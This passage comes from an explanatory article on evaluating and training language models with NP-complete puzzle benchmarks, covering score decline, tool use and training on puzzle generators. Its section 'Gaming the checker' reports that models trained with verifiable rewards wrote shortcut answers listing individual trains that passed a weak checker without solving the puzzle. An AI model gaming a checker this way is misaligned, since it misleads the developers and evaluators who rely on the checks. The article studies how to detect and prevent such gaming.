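The rewriting also introduced some errors. Three human annotators checked a sample of 480 statements and judged 20 unfaithful to the original problem. Sayeedi and colleagues removed those 20, but a similar share of the unsampled statements may also be unfaithful, and failures on those would lower the scores for both classes.

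These figures aren't comparable with NPPC's. A model can score well on P2NPCBench without being able to solve a single large instance itself, because the program it writes does the searching. A model that solves every small instance itself can still write a program that fails on the largest test case.

### Why do scores fall as instances grow?

A falling curve could mean that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning, that its output limit is too small, that small errors accumulate over a long answer, or that the model gives up early. Each cause should produce different error types, response lengths and curve shapes, so experiments can partly separate them.

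In *MathConstraint*, answers that hit the length limit account for half of GPT-5.5's failures, two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.7's and three-quarters of Kimi K2.6's. Among puzzles finished within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved 80%, Kimi K2.6 71%, Claude Opus 4.7 70%, and Grok 4.20, which almost never hit the limit, 58%. The unfinished puzzles are probably harder, so a higher limit would not raise the overall scores to these figures, but it could change the ranking.

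To test directly whether the limit was lowering QwQ-32B's scores, Yang and colleagues retested the model with a higher limit and everything else the same. The scores hardly moved. A model can therefore reach the limit even when more room would not help, for instance if it is repeating the same reasoning.

Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid the problem by shrinking puzzles until the expected response fits within the token limit. For the Tower of Hanoi, they estimate the response length from the list of moves and leave out the model's thinking. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens. This ensures enough room to write the answer, but a model often needs many more tokens to find it.

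**Accumulating slips.** Suppose a model handles each clause of a 3-SAT formula correctly with the same probability, however long the formula is. Its success rate on a formula with m clauses then follows from its rate at 30:

S(m) = S(30)^(m/30).

The next table compares this rule with NPPC's results for two models.

| Clauses | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted | 36% | 26% | 18% | 13% | 9% | 7% |
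| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured | 36% | 19% | 14% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, predicted | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1, measured | 97% | 91% | 83% | 64% | 23% | 13% |

Claude's scores fall somewhat faster than the rule predicts but have roughly the same shape. This is consistent with its short responses, which include little checking of the values chosen, so each extra clause adds a chance of a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's scores don't follow the rule at all. Even if the number of steps grew with the square of the formula's length, the rule would predict about 80% at 80 clauses. Chance variation in the 30-clause score can't explain the difference either, since a true rate of 93% there would still give about 60% at 80 clauses under the same assumption.

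Something other than a constant slip rate must therefore affect DeepSeek-R1 above about 50 variables. It may lose track of which clauses it has dealt with, or stop working systematically. A hard limit on output length could also cause a sudden drop, but its responses should then be longest at the hardest levels, and across the benchmark they got shorter there.

A model that gives up early leaves part of its budget unused and guesses. DeepSeek-R1's shorter responses at high levels and its remarks about guessing both fit this description. But when every puzzle in a test has a solution, the checker can't distinguish an abandoned search from a mistake made during a full one.

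Including puzzles without a solution helps to separate the models, because a model can then claim that no solution exists instead of finding one. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly claimed this for most of the solvable puzzles in *MathConstraint*, and Grok 4.20 did so for at least 94 of the 228. Grok wrote about 21,000 tokens per puzzle, so it seems to have searched at length and then concluded from its failure that no solution existed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually made the opposite error, offering a solution that broke a constraint.

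**Limits on reasoning.** The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the other explanations are unlikely. In P2NPCBench, the model writes a program and the computer carries out every step, so the model can't lose its place in a long calculation. Sayeedi and colleagues ran the programs for the NP-complete problems under limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. The average score rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so few programs failed just because they were slow.

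Of the failed test cases for NP-complete problems, 44.1% were crashes, 33.2% were wrong outputs and 22.7% were timeouts. Almost half of the crashes came from broken or unfinished code, which is closer to a formatting failure than to a reasoning failure. The wrong outputs are better evidence of reasoning failures because their causes included misread constraints and rules of thumb used in place of an exact method, although mishandled edge cases and faulty output formats also contributed.

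For models that solve puzzles by hand, NPPC's 3-SAT levels mostly test bookkeeping. An evaluator could also test search by keeping 80 clauses and reducing the variables from 80 to 19. The prompt would stay about the same length, but the clause-to-variable ratio would rise from 1 to 4.2, close to the point where random formulas are hardest. If a model's score stayed level, its failures at 80 variables would come mostly from the length of the clause list. If the score dropped, the model would also have trouble with search.

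## What changes when the model can run code?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from models that worked in text alone. With a code tool, the model writes a program, the evaluator's software runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model continues from there. The program searches for a solution, so the model has to translate the puzzle into code and choose a method.

3-SAT needs almost no translation, because SAT solvers take a clause such as (x1 or not x2 or not x3) as the list [1, −2, −3]. For vertex cover, the model needs one variable per node, one clause per edge requiring at least one end to be in the cover, and a rule that at most k variables are true.

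The travelling salesman problem is easier to get wrong. A natural translation for the solver requires only that each city have exactly one city before it and one after it. In the four-city example, two separate round trips, A–B–A and C–D–C, meet this requirement with a total length of 8, under the limit of 11. The solver would return them as a solution, and the checker would reject them because the model left out the requirement of a single loop.

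When the model can run code, its choice of method also matters. A loop over all assignments solves a 20-variable formula in seconds but would not finish one with 80 variables in any practical amount of time. A SAT solver handles the larger formula almost instantly.

### BeyondBench with and without tools

Srivastava and colleagues ran nine models on *BeyondBench* with no tools, with a calculator, with a Python interpreter limited to its standard libraries, with web search, and with all three together. The table gives scores averaged over the easy, medium and hard suites, and separate scores for the hard suite, which contains the NP-complete problems.

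| Model | No tools | Python | All tools | Hard suite, no tools | Hard suite, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 79.8% | 83.6% | 50.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 77.3% | 81.7% | 41.4% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 57.7% | 82.0% | 22.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 42.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.1% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 59.6% | 67.2% |

Web search added only about 0.3 points, because the answers to newly generated puzzles aren't online. On fixed sets of competition questions, web search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points.

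GPT-5-nano's 43.9-point gain from having all tools probably overstates the effect of tools. Python can already do arithmetic, so adding a calculator and a nearly useless web search should change little, yet the model's average rose from 57.7% with Python alone to 82.0% with all tools. The all-tools scores match the main results, where the GPT-5 models ran at maximum reasoning effort. In a separate experiment on easy tasks, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5-nano's score from 52% to 96%, much like the rise from 58% to 96% in the tool comparison. If the runs without tools used less reasoning effort, that difference explains part of the 43.9-point gain. The 19.6-point gain from Python alone is a safer estimate of the effect of tools.

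Rankings can also change if some models have tools and others don't. In the main results, GPT-5 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 83.6% to 76.0%, but only GPT-5 had tools. When both have all tools, they score nearly the same, and without tools GPT-OSS-120B scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably also had tools when it scored 56.2% on the hard suite in the main results, since it scored only 42.1% without them.

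Even with Python, GPT-5 failed 31% of the satisfiability puzzles. These have at most eight variables, so a program could solve any of them by trying at most 256 assignments. The failures must therefore come from steps such as writing the program or copying out its result. Srivastava and colleagues measured some of these steps and found that GPT-5's tool calls succeeded 94.2% of the time, its code was correct 91.3% of the time, and it interpreted the results correctly 88.7% of the time. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 41.2%, 37.4% and 32.1%.

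### MathConstraint with a solver

Pati and colleagues gave their twelve models a Python tool that included the SAT solvers in the PySAT library and the general constraint solver Z3. Each call could run for at most 60 seconds and had no network access. Each call also started a new process, so the model had to resend its data every time. The models could make up to eight rounds of calls but weren't told about this limit. Pati and colleagues also removed the software that their own checker uses.

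| Model | No tools | With solver | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | +37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | +24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | +23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | +18.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
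| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |

The paper's reported average gain of 28 points covers only the six models used to select the puzzles. The other six gained 11 points on average. Some of the difference may come from the selection, since some puzzles could have entered the set because a model failed them by bad luck, and that model would often do better on a second attempt even without tools.

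Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most. It ran without extended reasoning, so it had little opportunity to search before answering when it had no tools, and the solver made up for that. Llama 3.3 70B also gained a lot, but its 31.9% is hardly better than the 30.7% it would have scored by always answering "no solution".

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained little from tools, partly because it rarely finished within the round limit. In 180 runs it reached the limit without submitting an answer, and only 19 of those runs passed when the evaluator marked the last message instead. GPT-5.5 also failed to submit an answer in 88 runs, but 67 of those passed on their last message. On the easier set, tools lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 82.7% to 71.8%.

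Pati and colleagues measured how much the round limit matters by cutting the recorded runs short and scoring what each model had by then. Halving the limit to four rounds lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a model that knew it had only four rounds might have worked faster.

With the solver, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether a solution existed for 94.2% of the puzzles but gave a fully correct answer for only 80.9%. A solver that finds a solution also returns it, so the checker would have accepted the answer if the model had translated the puzzle correctly and copied the result accurately. The 13-point gap therefore probably comes mostly from faulty translations, copying errors and guesses.

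The models also differed in method. Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44% of its calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote brute-force loops in 60% of its own. Half of Llama's calls used NetworkX, a graph library not listed among the sandbox's packages, so many of those calls presumably failed.

### Can code defeat an NP-complete benchmark?

Yang and colleagues argue that tools can't make NPPC trivial, because NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm and are "computationally intractable even with specialized tools". They didn't test models with tools, and list this as a limitation. They expect harder levels to push models towards using tools, and note that some models already write code in their answers, although nothing runs it.

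The argument is flawed because a problem can lack a polynomial-time method and still have a practical one. Short programs can solve the published NPPC levels examined earlier, so at those sizes a model with a code tool faces much the same task as on a problem in P.

An evaluator could make the instances larger, but the cost of doing so depends on the problem. NPPC's prompts averaged about 2,900 tokens. Three cases show how differently they would grow:

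- **Travelling salesman.** A table for 300 cities has 44,850 distances, or about 90,000 tokens at two tokens each. Concorde usually solves classical instances of up to that size in a fraction of a second, so the prompt becomes unwieldy long before the solver struggles.
- **3-SAT.** Planted formulas with 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, built to hide the solution from local search and Gaussian elimination, should defeat current solvers. At ten tokens per clause, they take about 50,000 tokens.
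- **Subset sum.** Longer numbers work better than more numbers. With 200 numbers of 60 digits each, a table of reachable totals is impossibly large, and matching sums from the two halves of the list would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The list has only 12,000 digits, so it fits in several thousand tokens.

For some problems, larger instances can therefore stay hard even when the model can run code. But if the model has to retype the instance into its program, a 50,000-token formula would take at least as many tokens of output. One wrong sign could change the answer, so the test would measure how accurately the model copies.

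A more basic difficulty is that models that rely on solvers will also fail any instance that no solver can handle. They would all score zero on a benchmark made up of such instances, so it couldn't distinguish between them. When models can use tools, a useful instance has to be one that standard methods can't solve but a better method can.

### Instances with a hidden method

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind called Merlin-Bench. It is for agents, which are models running in software that lets them read files and write and run programs. Its instances have a special structure that makes them quick to solve, but the agent isn't told what it is.

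One of its satisfiability cases has 33,280 variables, 112,640 clauses that must be true, and 14,080 weighted clauses that may be false but add a penalty when they are. The answer must keep the total penalty within a limit, which the generator sets to the lowest possible total. The variables fall into 320 groups that share no clauses, and in each group 16 variables determine all the others. An agent that discovers this can try the 65,536 settings of those 16 variables in each group separately, about 21 million in all, whereas trying every assignment of the full set of variables is infeasible.

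In another case, each of the 118,200 compulsory clauses originally has the form (not x or y), which means "if x, then y". Finding the assignment with the lowest total penalty is then a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points in a network. Standard algorithms solve this quickly. To disguise the pattern, the generator swaps true and false for about half of the variables. An agent can undo this by following the clauses from variable to variable, because a clause with two "nots", or none, must contain exactly one swapped variable. This recovers the original pattern, except that every "if x, then y" may become "if y, then x", and the minimum-cut method still works in that case.

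A construction agent prepares each case. It searches the literature for a suitable structure, then writes the generator, a reference solution and the checker. GPT-5.6 Sol must be able to finish the case when given the structure and the reference solution, and at least one weaker model must fail without them. These requirements may affect the scores, since they favour cases that weaker models fail but GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with this help. Building all 100 cases took four to five days, including one or two days of human review.

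For each test, the evaluator generates an instance from a new seed and puts it in a file with the task description and the answer format. The evaluator withholds the structure, the generator's private data and the reference solution. The agent has 600 seconds to read the task, write and run its programs, and submit, and the first rejected submission ends the attempt. The instance's length hardly matters, because the agent's programs read the data from the file and the model never has to retype it.

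Of the 100 cases, 36 require a certificate that the checker verifies in one step, as in NPPC. Another 40 are interactive, and the agent must answer random challenges from the checker. This can establish claims that have no known short certificate, such as that two graphs have different structures. The checker sends 24 graphs at once, each a copy of one of the two originals, secretly chosen and with its nodes renamed at random. The agent must identify which original each copy came from. If the two graphs had the same structure, the agent could only guess, and would get all 24 right about once in 17 million attempts. The remaining 24 cases use existing proof checkers, including Lean and a standard format for proofs that a formula has no solution.

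Shu and colleagues tested ten models, one of them in two different agent programs.

| Model | Agent program | Certificates (36) | Interactive (40) | Proof checkers (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
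| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Harness | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Codex | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Codex | 18 | 7 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Codex | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

The models' scores differ least on the certificate cases, where they range from 16 to 24. DeepSeek V4 Pro's total differs by four points between the two agent programs, so small gaps in the table may reflect the software around the model. Scores also vary by chance. Over three further runs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, and Terra averaged 41.3 with a standard deviation of 2.9.

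Without tools, Sol's score on 18 certificate cases fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. This is unsurprising, since the answer to one network case must give a number for each of 24,704 edges. In a separate test on 18 cases from problems in P, such as 2-SAT, the three GPT-5.6 models solved 17, 17 and 18 with tools. That supports Yang and colleagues' point that code makes problems in P too easy. The harder satisfiability cases also have fast methods, but the agent has to discover which one applies. Terra solved one of six and Sol solved three.

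Shu and colleagues also tried to separate the difficulty of finding a method from the difficulty of carrying it out. On the 40 interactive cases, Terra passed 9 with the standard instructions and again passed 9 with a general hint about the type of problem. It passed 14 with practical advice, such as saving the checker's messages and leaving time to submit, and 22 when the prompt explained how the instance was built and outlined a strategy. Finding the structure was a large part of the difficulty, but Terra still failed 18 cases after being told what to look for.

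### What a score shows in each setting

A score without tools measures how long a model can work through a puzzle in text without losing its place. It is weak evidence of whether the model could solve the puzzle by writing a program, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain on *MathConstraint* shows. The evaluator also has to be sure the model has no tools, since Srivastava and colleagues suspect some commercial models run code internally.

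With tools and ordinary instances, a high score shows that the model can translate a puzzle, pick a workable method and finish within the limits. It doesn't show that the model can search, because the solver does the searching. A low score can come from a failure at any of these steps, so the evaluator needs the logs of the tool calls to tell whether the model translated the puzzle wrongly or ran out of rounds. Giving the model a correct translation and asking it only to run the solver would separate these two failures directly.

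Hidden structure also tests insight, but a pass doesn't prove that the agent found the structure. A general-purpose solver might solve the instance without it, and the difficulty check ensures only that at least one weaker model fails. An evaluator could run standard solvers on each instance for the same 600 seconds and drop those they solve. For the rest, reading the agent's program would show whether the agent used the intended method, found another one, or succeeded by luck.

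## What happens when models train on the same generators?

Training a model to improve at NP-complete puzzles requires a large supply of them and an automatic way to check the answers. A benchmark's generator and checker provide both, and many are public. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers already train models on such problems. The NPPC benchmark has a checker for each of its 25 problems, and a pass-or-fail verdict is enough for a reward, although Li and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks in *NP-Engine* lists NPPC as having no checker and as unsuitable for training.

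The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each puzzle, the model writes several answers and the checker scores them. Training then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same puzzle. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. A model with a 1% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would fail all eight attempts on 92% of puzzles, so developers usually start with easy puzzles.

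Researchers have built libraries of generators for this purpose. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 generators with checkers, in areas from algebra to graph theory and games. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 for puzzles that include images.

### NP-Engine and Forge

In October 2025, Li and colleagues used the ten optimisation tasks of *NP-Engine* to train the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The reward is the sum of two parts. The first is 1 if the answer is in the required format and −1 otherwise. The second is the ratio between the model's result and a heuristic's if the answer is valid, and −1.5 if it is not. A correctly formatted travelling-salesman tour twice as long as the heuristic's therefore scores 1.5, and one that misses a city scores −0.5.

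*Forge*, published by the same team in May 2026, reports the same main result and adds comparisons. Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 instances in three stages, each ordered from easy to hard, then tested on 1,000 larger ones. The next table gives the share of valid answers, the average quality ratio (counting invalid answers as 0), and the average score on five unrelated tests of logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following.

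| Training | Valid answers | Quality ratio | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 14.6% | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the ten tasks | 93.1% | 46.6% | 53.6 |
| The same, with a pass-or-fail reward | 86.6% | 17.8% | 51.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on the tasks and on maths questions | 91.3% | 51.3% | 54.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths questions only | – | – | 53.9 |
| Supervised training on a larger model's solutions | 56.8% | 43.0% | 38.4 |

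The abstract of *Forge* gives the untrained model's 29.6% and 14.6% as GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o actually scored 62.1% and 36.2%.

After training, the small model gave valid answers slightly more often than OpenAI's o3 (93.1% against 91.5%), but o3's quality ratio was 76.9%. On the two route-planning tasks, the travelling salesman problem and Hamiltonian cycle, valid answers rose from 3.5% to 98.2%, while the quality ratio reached only 28.9%. *NP-Engine* sets no length limit on tours, so any list that contains every city once is valid. In a separate run on the travelling salesman problem alone, every tour was valid, but the average ratio was 29%, so the tours were roughly three and a half times as long as the heuristic's. If the cities were random points in a square, visiting 50 of them in random order would give a tour about 4.6 times as long as the shortest. The model learned to list every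 city but seems to have learned little about finding short tours.

It did better on the subset-selection tasks, which include subset sum and knapsack. Its share of valid answers on these tasks rose from 26.7% to 93.7%, and its quality ratio rose from 15.2% to 79.1%.

Li and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the small model imitated 10,000 solutions written by Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model. The small model then gave valid routes only 22% of the time, but those routes had an average ratio of about 76%, compared with 29% after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues write that imitation overfits to solution patterns, and the 12-point loss on unrelated tests supports this. On the tasks themselves, though, the model seems to have learned a better method that it often failed to complete, although its valid answers may instead have come from the easier instances.

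The gains on unrelated tests are small. The largest was 6.1 points on instruction-following, where a reward for correct formatting could plausibly have helped. The 4.1-point gain on the 198-question science test is eight more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Training on maths questions alone raised the average by 3.5 points, about as much as the puzzles did. Li and colleagues report that training on more tasks improves transfer, but the gain was 2.6 points with three tasks, 2.5 with five and 3.2 with all ten.

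### Settling for one kind of answer

A pass-or-fail reward scores all valid answers the same, so it doesn't train a model to find better ones. In *Forge*, training with this kind of reward raised the share of valid answers to 86.6%, but the quality ratio was 17.8%, barely above the untrained model's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that rewarding quality does not fully solve the problem, because GRPO strengthens the first good answer it finds and the model stops trying alternatives. They attribute this to the objective GRPO implicitly minimises, which roughly penalises a model for giving bad answers but not for ignoring some of the good ones.

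Their remedy adds a second training target that spreads probability over all the answers in a group in proportion to e^(reward/α), for a constant α. If α is 1 and four answers earn rewards of 1, 0.83, 0.71 and 0, their target shares are 34%, 29%, 25% and 12%. The second- and third-best answers therefore keep substantial probability. The invalid answer, with reward 0, also gets a share, which the ordinary GRPO objective has to reduce.

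On the *NP-Engine* tasks, the remedy raised the quality ratio from 40.1% to 43.9% and the share of valid answers from 83.4% to 85.3%. In a run trained on mathematics, it raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 42.5% to 44.5%. These gains are modest, and the evidence that diversity caused them is mixed. Li and colleagues report that their model's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's, meaning they were more predictable, although one would expect the opposite from more varied answers. They interpret the lower entropy as confidence in each step.

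Response length may be more informative. Under GRPO, responses shrank to fewer than 200 tokens, compared with about 400 under the new method. Writing out a tour of 50 cities takes about 100 tokens, so responses that short leave almost no room to compare tours.

### Memorising instances or learning the generator

Yang and colleagues argue that an unlimited supply of instances prevents models from memorising answers and overfitting. Srivastava and colleagues put numbers on this for *BeyondBench*. They count more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and random seeds for each task. If a training corpus contains fewer than 10¹² puzzles, the chance that it includes a particular test puzzle is below

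10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 1/1,000.

By this estimate, a test of 1,000 puzzles would share at most about one with the corpus, too few to affect the score.

But the estimate depends on the number of different puzzles, and different seeds can produce the same puzzle. For satisfiability, Srivastava and colleagues claim only that there are more than 10¹² instances, and by the same calculation, 10¹² would give no protection. NPPC's easiest 3-SAT level has about 24 million possible formulas, ignoring the order of the clauses, so a large training run could cover many of them. With 80 variables and 80 clauses there are more than 10³⁰⁰, far too many to memorise.

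Srivastava and colleagues say that their argument covers only exact copies. In their view, a model that learns a general method from similar puzzles has learned a real skill, which their benchmark is meant to measure. To test the effect of training, they generated 66,000 puzzles with one seed, trained five models on them, and evaluated the models on puzzles from a different seed. The table shows the results of supervised training. Models trained with GRPO scored one or two points lower.

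| Model | All suites, before | All suites, after | Hard suite, before | Hard suite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.8% | 47.1% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 44.2% | 8.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1% | 57.4% | 16.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.3% | 61.1% | 22.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7% | 79.8% | 52.1% | 66.8% |

*BeyondBench* compares these gains with the effect of training Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions of a fixed benchmark. That training raises the model's score to 99.1% on GSM8K and 97.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training clearly raises scores less on *BeyondBench*.

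The gains are still large enough to change a ranking. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than the untrained 14-billion one. On the hard suite, the trained 14-billion model scored 34.2%, about the same as the untrained Qwen2.5-72B at 33.4%. An evaluator who didn't know which developers had trained on the generator's problems would misjudge which model was better in general.

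Srivastava and colleagues also claim that training hits a ceiling of about 40 to 45% because NP-complete problems remain fundamentally hard. But in their own table, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 52.1% to 66.8% on the hard suite. NP-completeness would also be a poor explanation for a ceiling on satisfiability puzzles with at most eight variables.

More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from the first fifth of the training data. This is consistent with the model quickly learning the answer format and a few rules of thumb, although the experiment can't show which rules. Some, such as rechecking every clause, would be useful anywhere, while others would work only on that generator's instances. For example, a model trained on NPPC could learn to solve 3-SAT just by setting the variables that appear with only one sign, and to assume that every puzzle has a solution.

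That 3-SAT method would work on any number of new formulas from the same generator but fail on formulas with four clauses per variable. The model's high score would not come from memorisation in the usual sense, and no check for duplicate questions would reveal the problem.

### Which gains survive a change of puzzle?

Several experiments test models on larger puzzles than those used in training. *SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small reasoning models on satisfiable formulas and raised the difficulty whenever a model did well enough. The 7-billion-parameter model started on formulas with 5 variables and 13 clauses and moved to harder ones after solving more than 75% of new formulas on the first attempt.

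They then tested both models on 1,000 formulas from ten harder levels not used in training. The share solved within three attempts rose from 36.1% to 64.2% for the larger model and from 10.1% to 24.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so much of what the models learned carried over to larger formulas. At the larger model's starting level, the share solved on the first attempt rose from 53.9% to 89.5%.

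Liu and colleagues rate difficulty with a formula that always increases with the number of clauses and ignores the peak near 4.27 clauses per variable. They argue that the peak matters for solvers but is hard to observe in step-by-step reasoning. Their ratings explained about 70% of the variation in two models' scores. This agrees with NPPC's results, where formula length seemed to cause most of the failures.

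The gains were smaller on tests of mathematics, science and programming, where the average rose from 43.4 to 48.2 for the smaller model and from 61.7 to 63.4 for the larger. Liu and colleagues report that further training added little. In a third round the smaller model fell back to 46.9, while the larger rose to 64.8, mostly because of one science test.

*Forge* also tests on larger instances than it trains on. Its hardest training tours had 35 to 45 cities, and its test tours had 45 to 55. On the test tours, 93.1% of answers were valid, so the gains carried over, at least in validity. The increase in size is small, however, and the instances come from the same generators.

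*Witness* (2026) reports a similar result for interactive puzzle games. After reinforcement learning on a fixed set of boards, models also improved on unseen boards with the same rules, and the performance gap between the two sets did not grow with training. In one game, the average number of levels completed on the trained boards rose from 1.19 to 6.44. *Witness* concludes that developers should vary the rules and don't need to vary the boards. Evaluators therefore learn little from new boards about whether a model can handle new rules.

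These experiments change the size or layout of the puzzles but not how they are built. A direct test of reliance on the generator would change the planting method. For example, an evaluator could train a model on simply planted 3-SAT formulas, then test it on balanced formulas with the same number of variables and clauses, where counting signs no longer helps. If the score stayed the same, the model would have learned something about satisfiability. The size of any drop would show how much it had relied on counting signs.

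### Gaming the checker

Training also rewards any answer that the checker wrongly accepts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents a case with generated logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

The usual checker tests only whether the rule labels the listed trains correctly. A model can therefore pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on, without finding a general rule. Some models, including GPT-5, wrote answers that looked like general rules but named individual cars.

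Helff and colleagues detect this by checking each answer twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy with every train and car renamed. A real rule, such as one about red cars, passes both checks, while a list of train names fails the second. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed only the first check, and GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none.

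Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had such training gave no shortcut answers. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B in the same way for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary checker and one with the renaming checker. With the ordinary checker, the rewards under the two checks separated at about step 250, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one small model, so it shows that a weak checker can cause shortcut answers but not how common they are.

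NP-complete puzzles leave a model less room to pass the checker without solving the problem, because a valid assignment or tour is everything the question asks for. The danger comes from faults in the checker, such as a subset-sum checker that lets a model use the same number twice. In a test, a model might find such a fault by chance once in ten thousand answers, which would hardly change its score. At that rate, a training run with 15,000 puzzles and eight answers to each would hit the fault about twelve times, and each time the training would make that kind of answer more likely.

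Renaming can help here too. A checker can renumber a puzzle's cities, translate the model's tour into the new numbers, and test it again. The invalid tour 3, −1, 0, 1 from the earlier example would then fail, because no city is called −1. Developers can also run a second, independently written checker on a sample of answers during training and look at every disagreement.

### Keeping part of the test out of training

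An evaluator can keep the size settings, the clause-to-variable ratio and the planting method secret, but only for a while. Each prompt reveals the sizes, and anyone who collects enough prompts can work out the rest. Testing a commercial model through an online service also sends the puzzles to the company that trains it, so changing the settings between evaluations is safer than relying on secrecy.

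Using several generators for the same problem makes each one's regularities less useful to a model trained on them. For 3-SAT, an evaluator could mix balanced and deceptive formulas with random ones labelled by a solver, and choose the clause-to-variable ratio separately for each formula. Keeping one generator private also helps an evaluator detect training on the public one. If a model does much better on the public generator than on the private one at the same sizes, and comparable models do not, its developer has probably trained it on the public one. The evaluator first has to confirm that the two sets are equally hard for models without such training.

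Holding out entire problem types is the strongest protection, but the evaluator has to choose them carefully. Independent set is a poor choice for a model that has trained on vertex cover, because the same method solves both. Bin packing or shortest common superstring would be a better test. Any held-out problem can stop being new, though, because a developer can write a generator for any well-known NP-complete problem in an afternoon and train a model on it.
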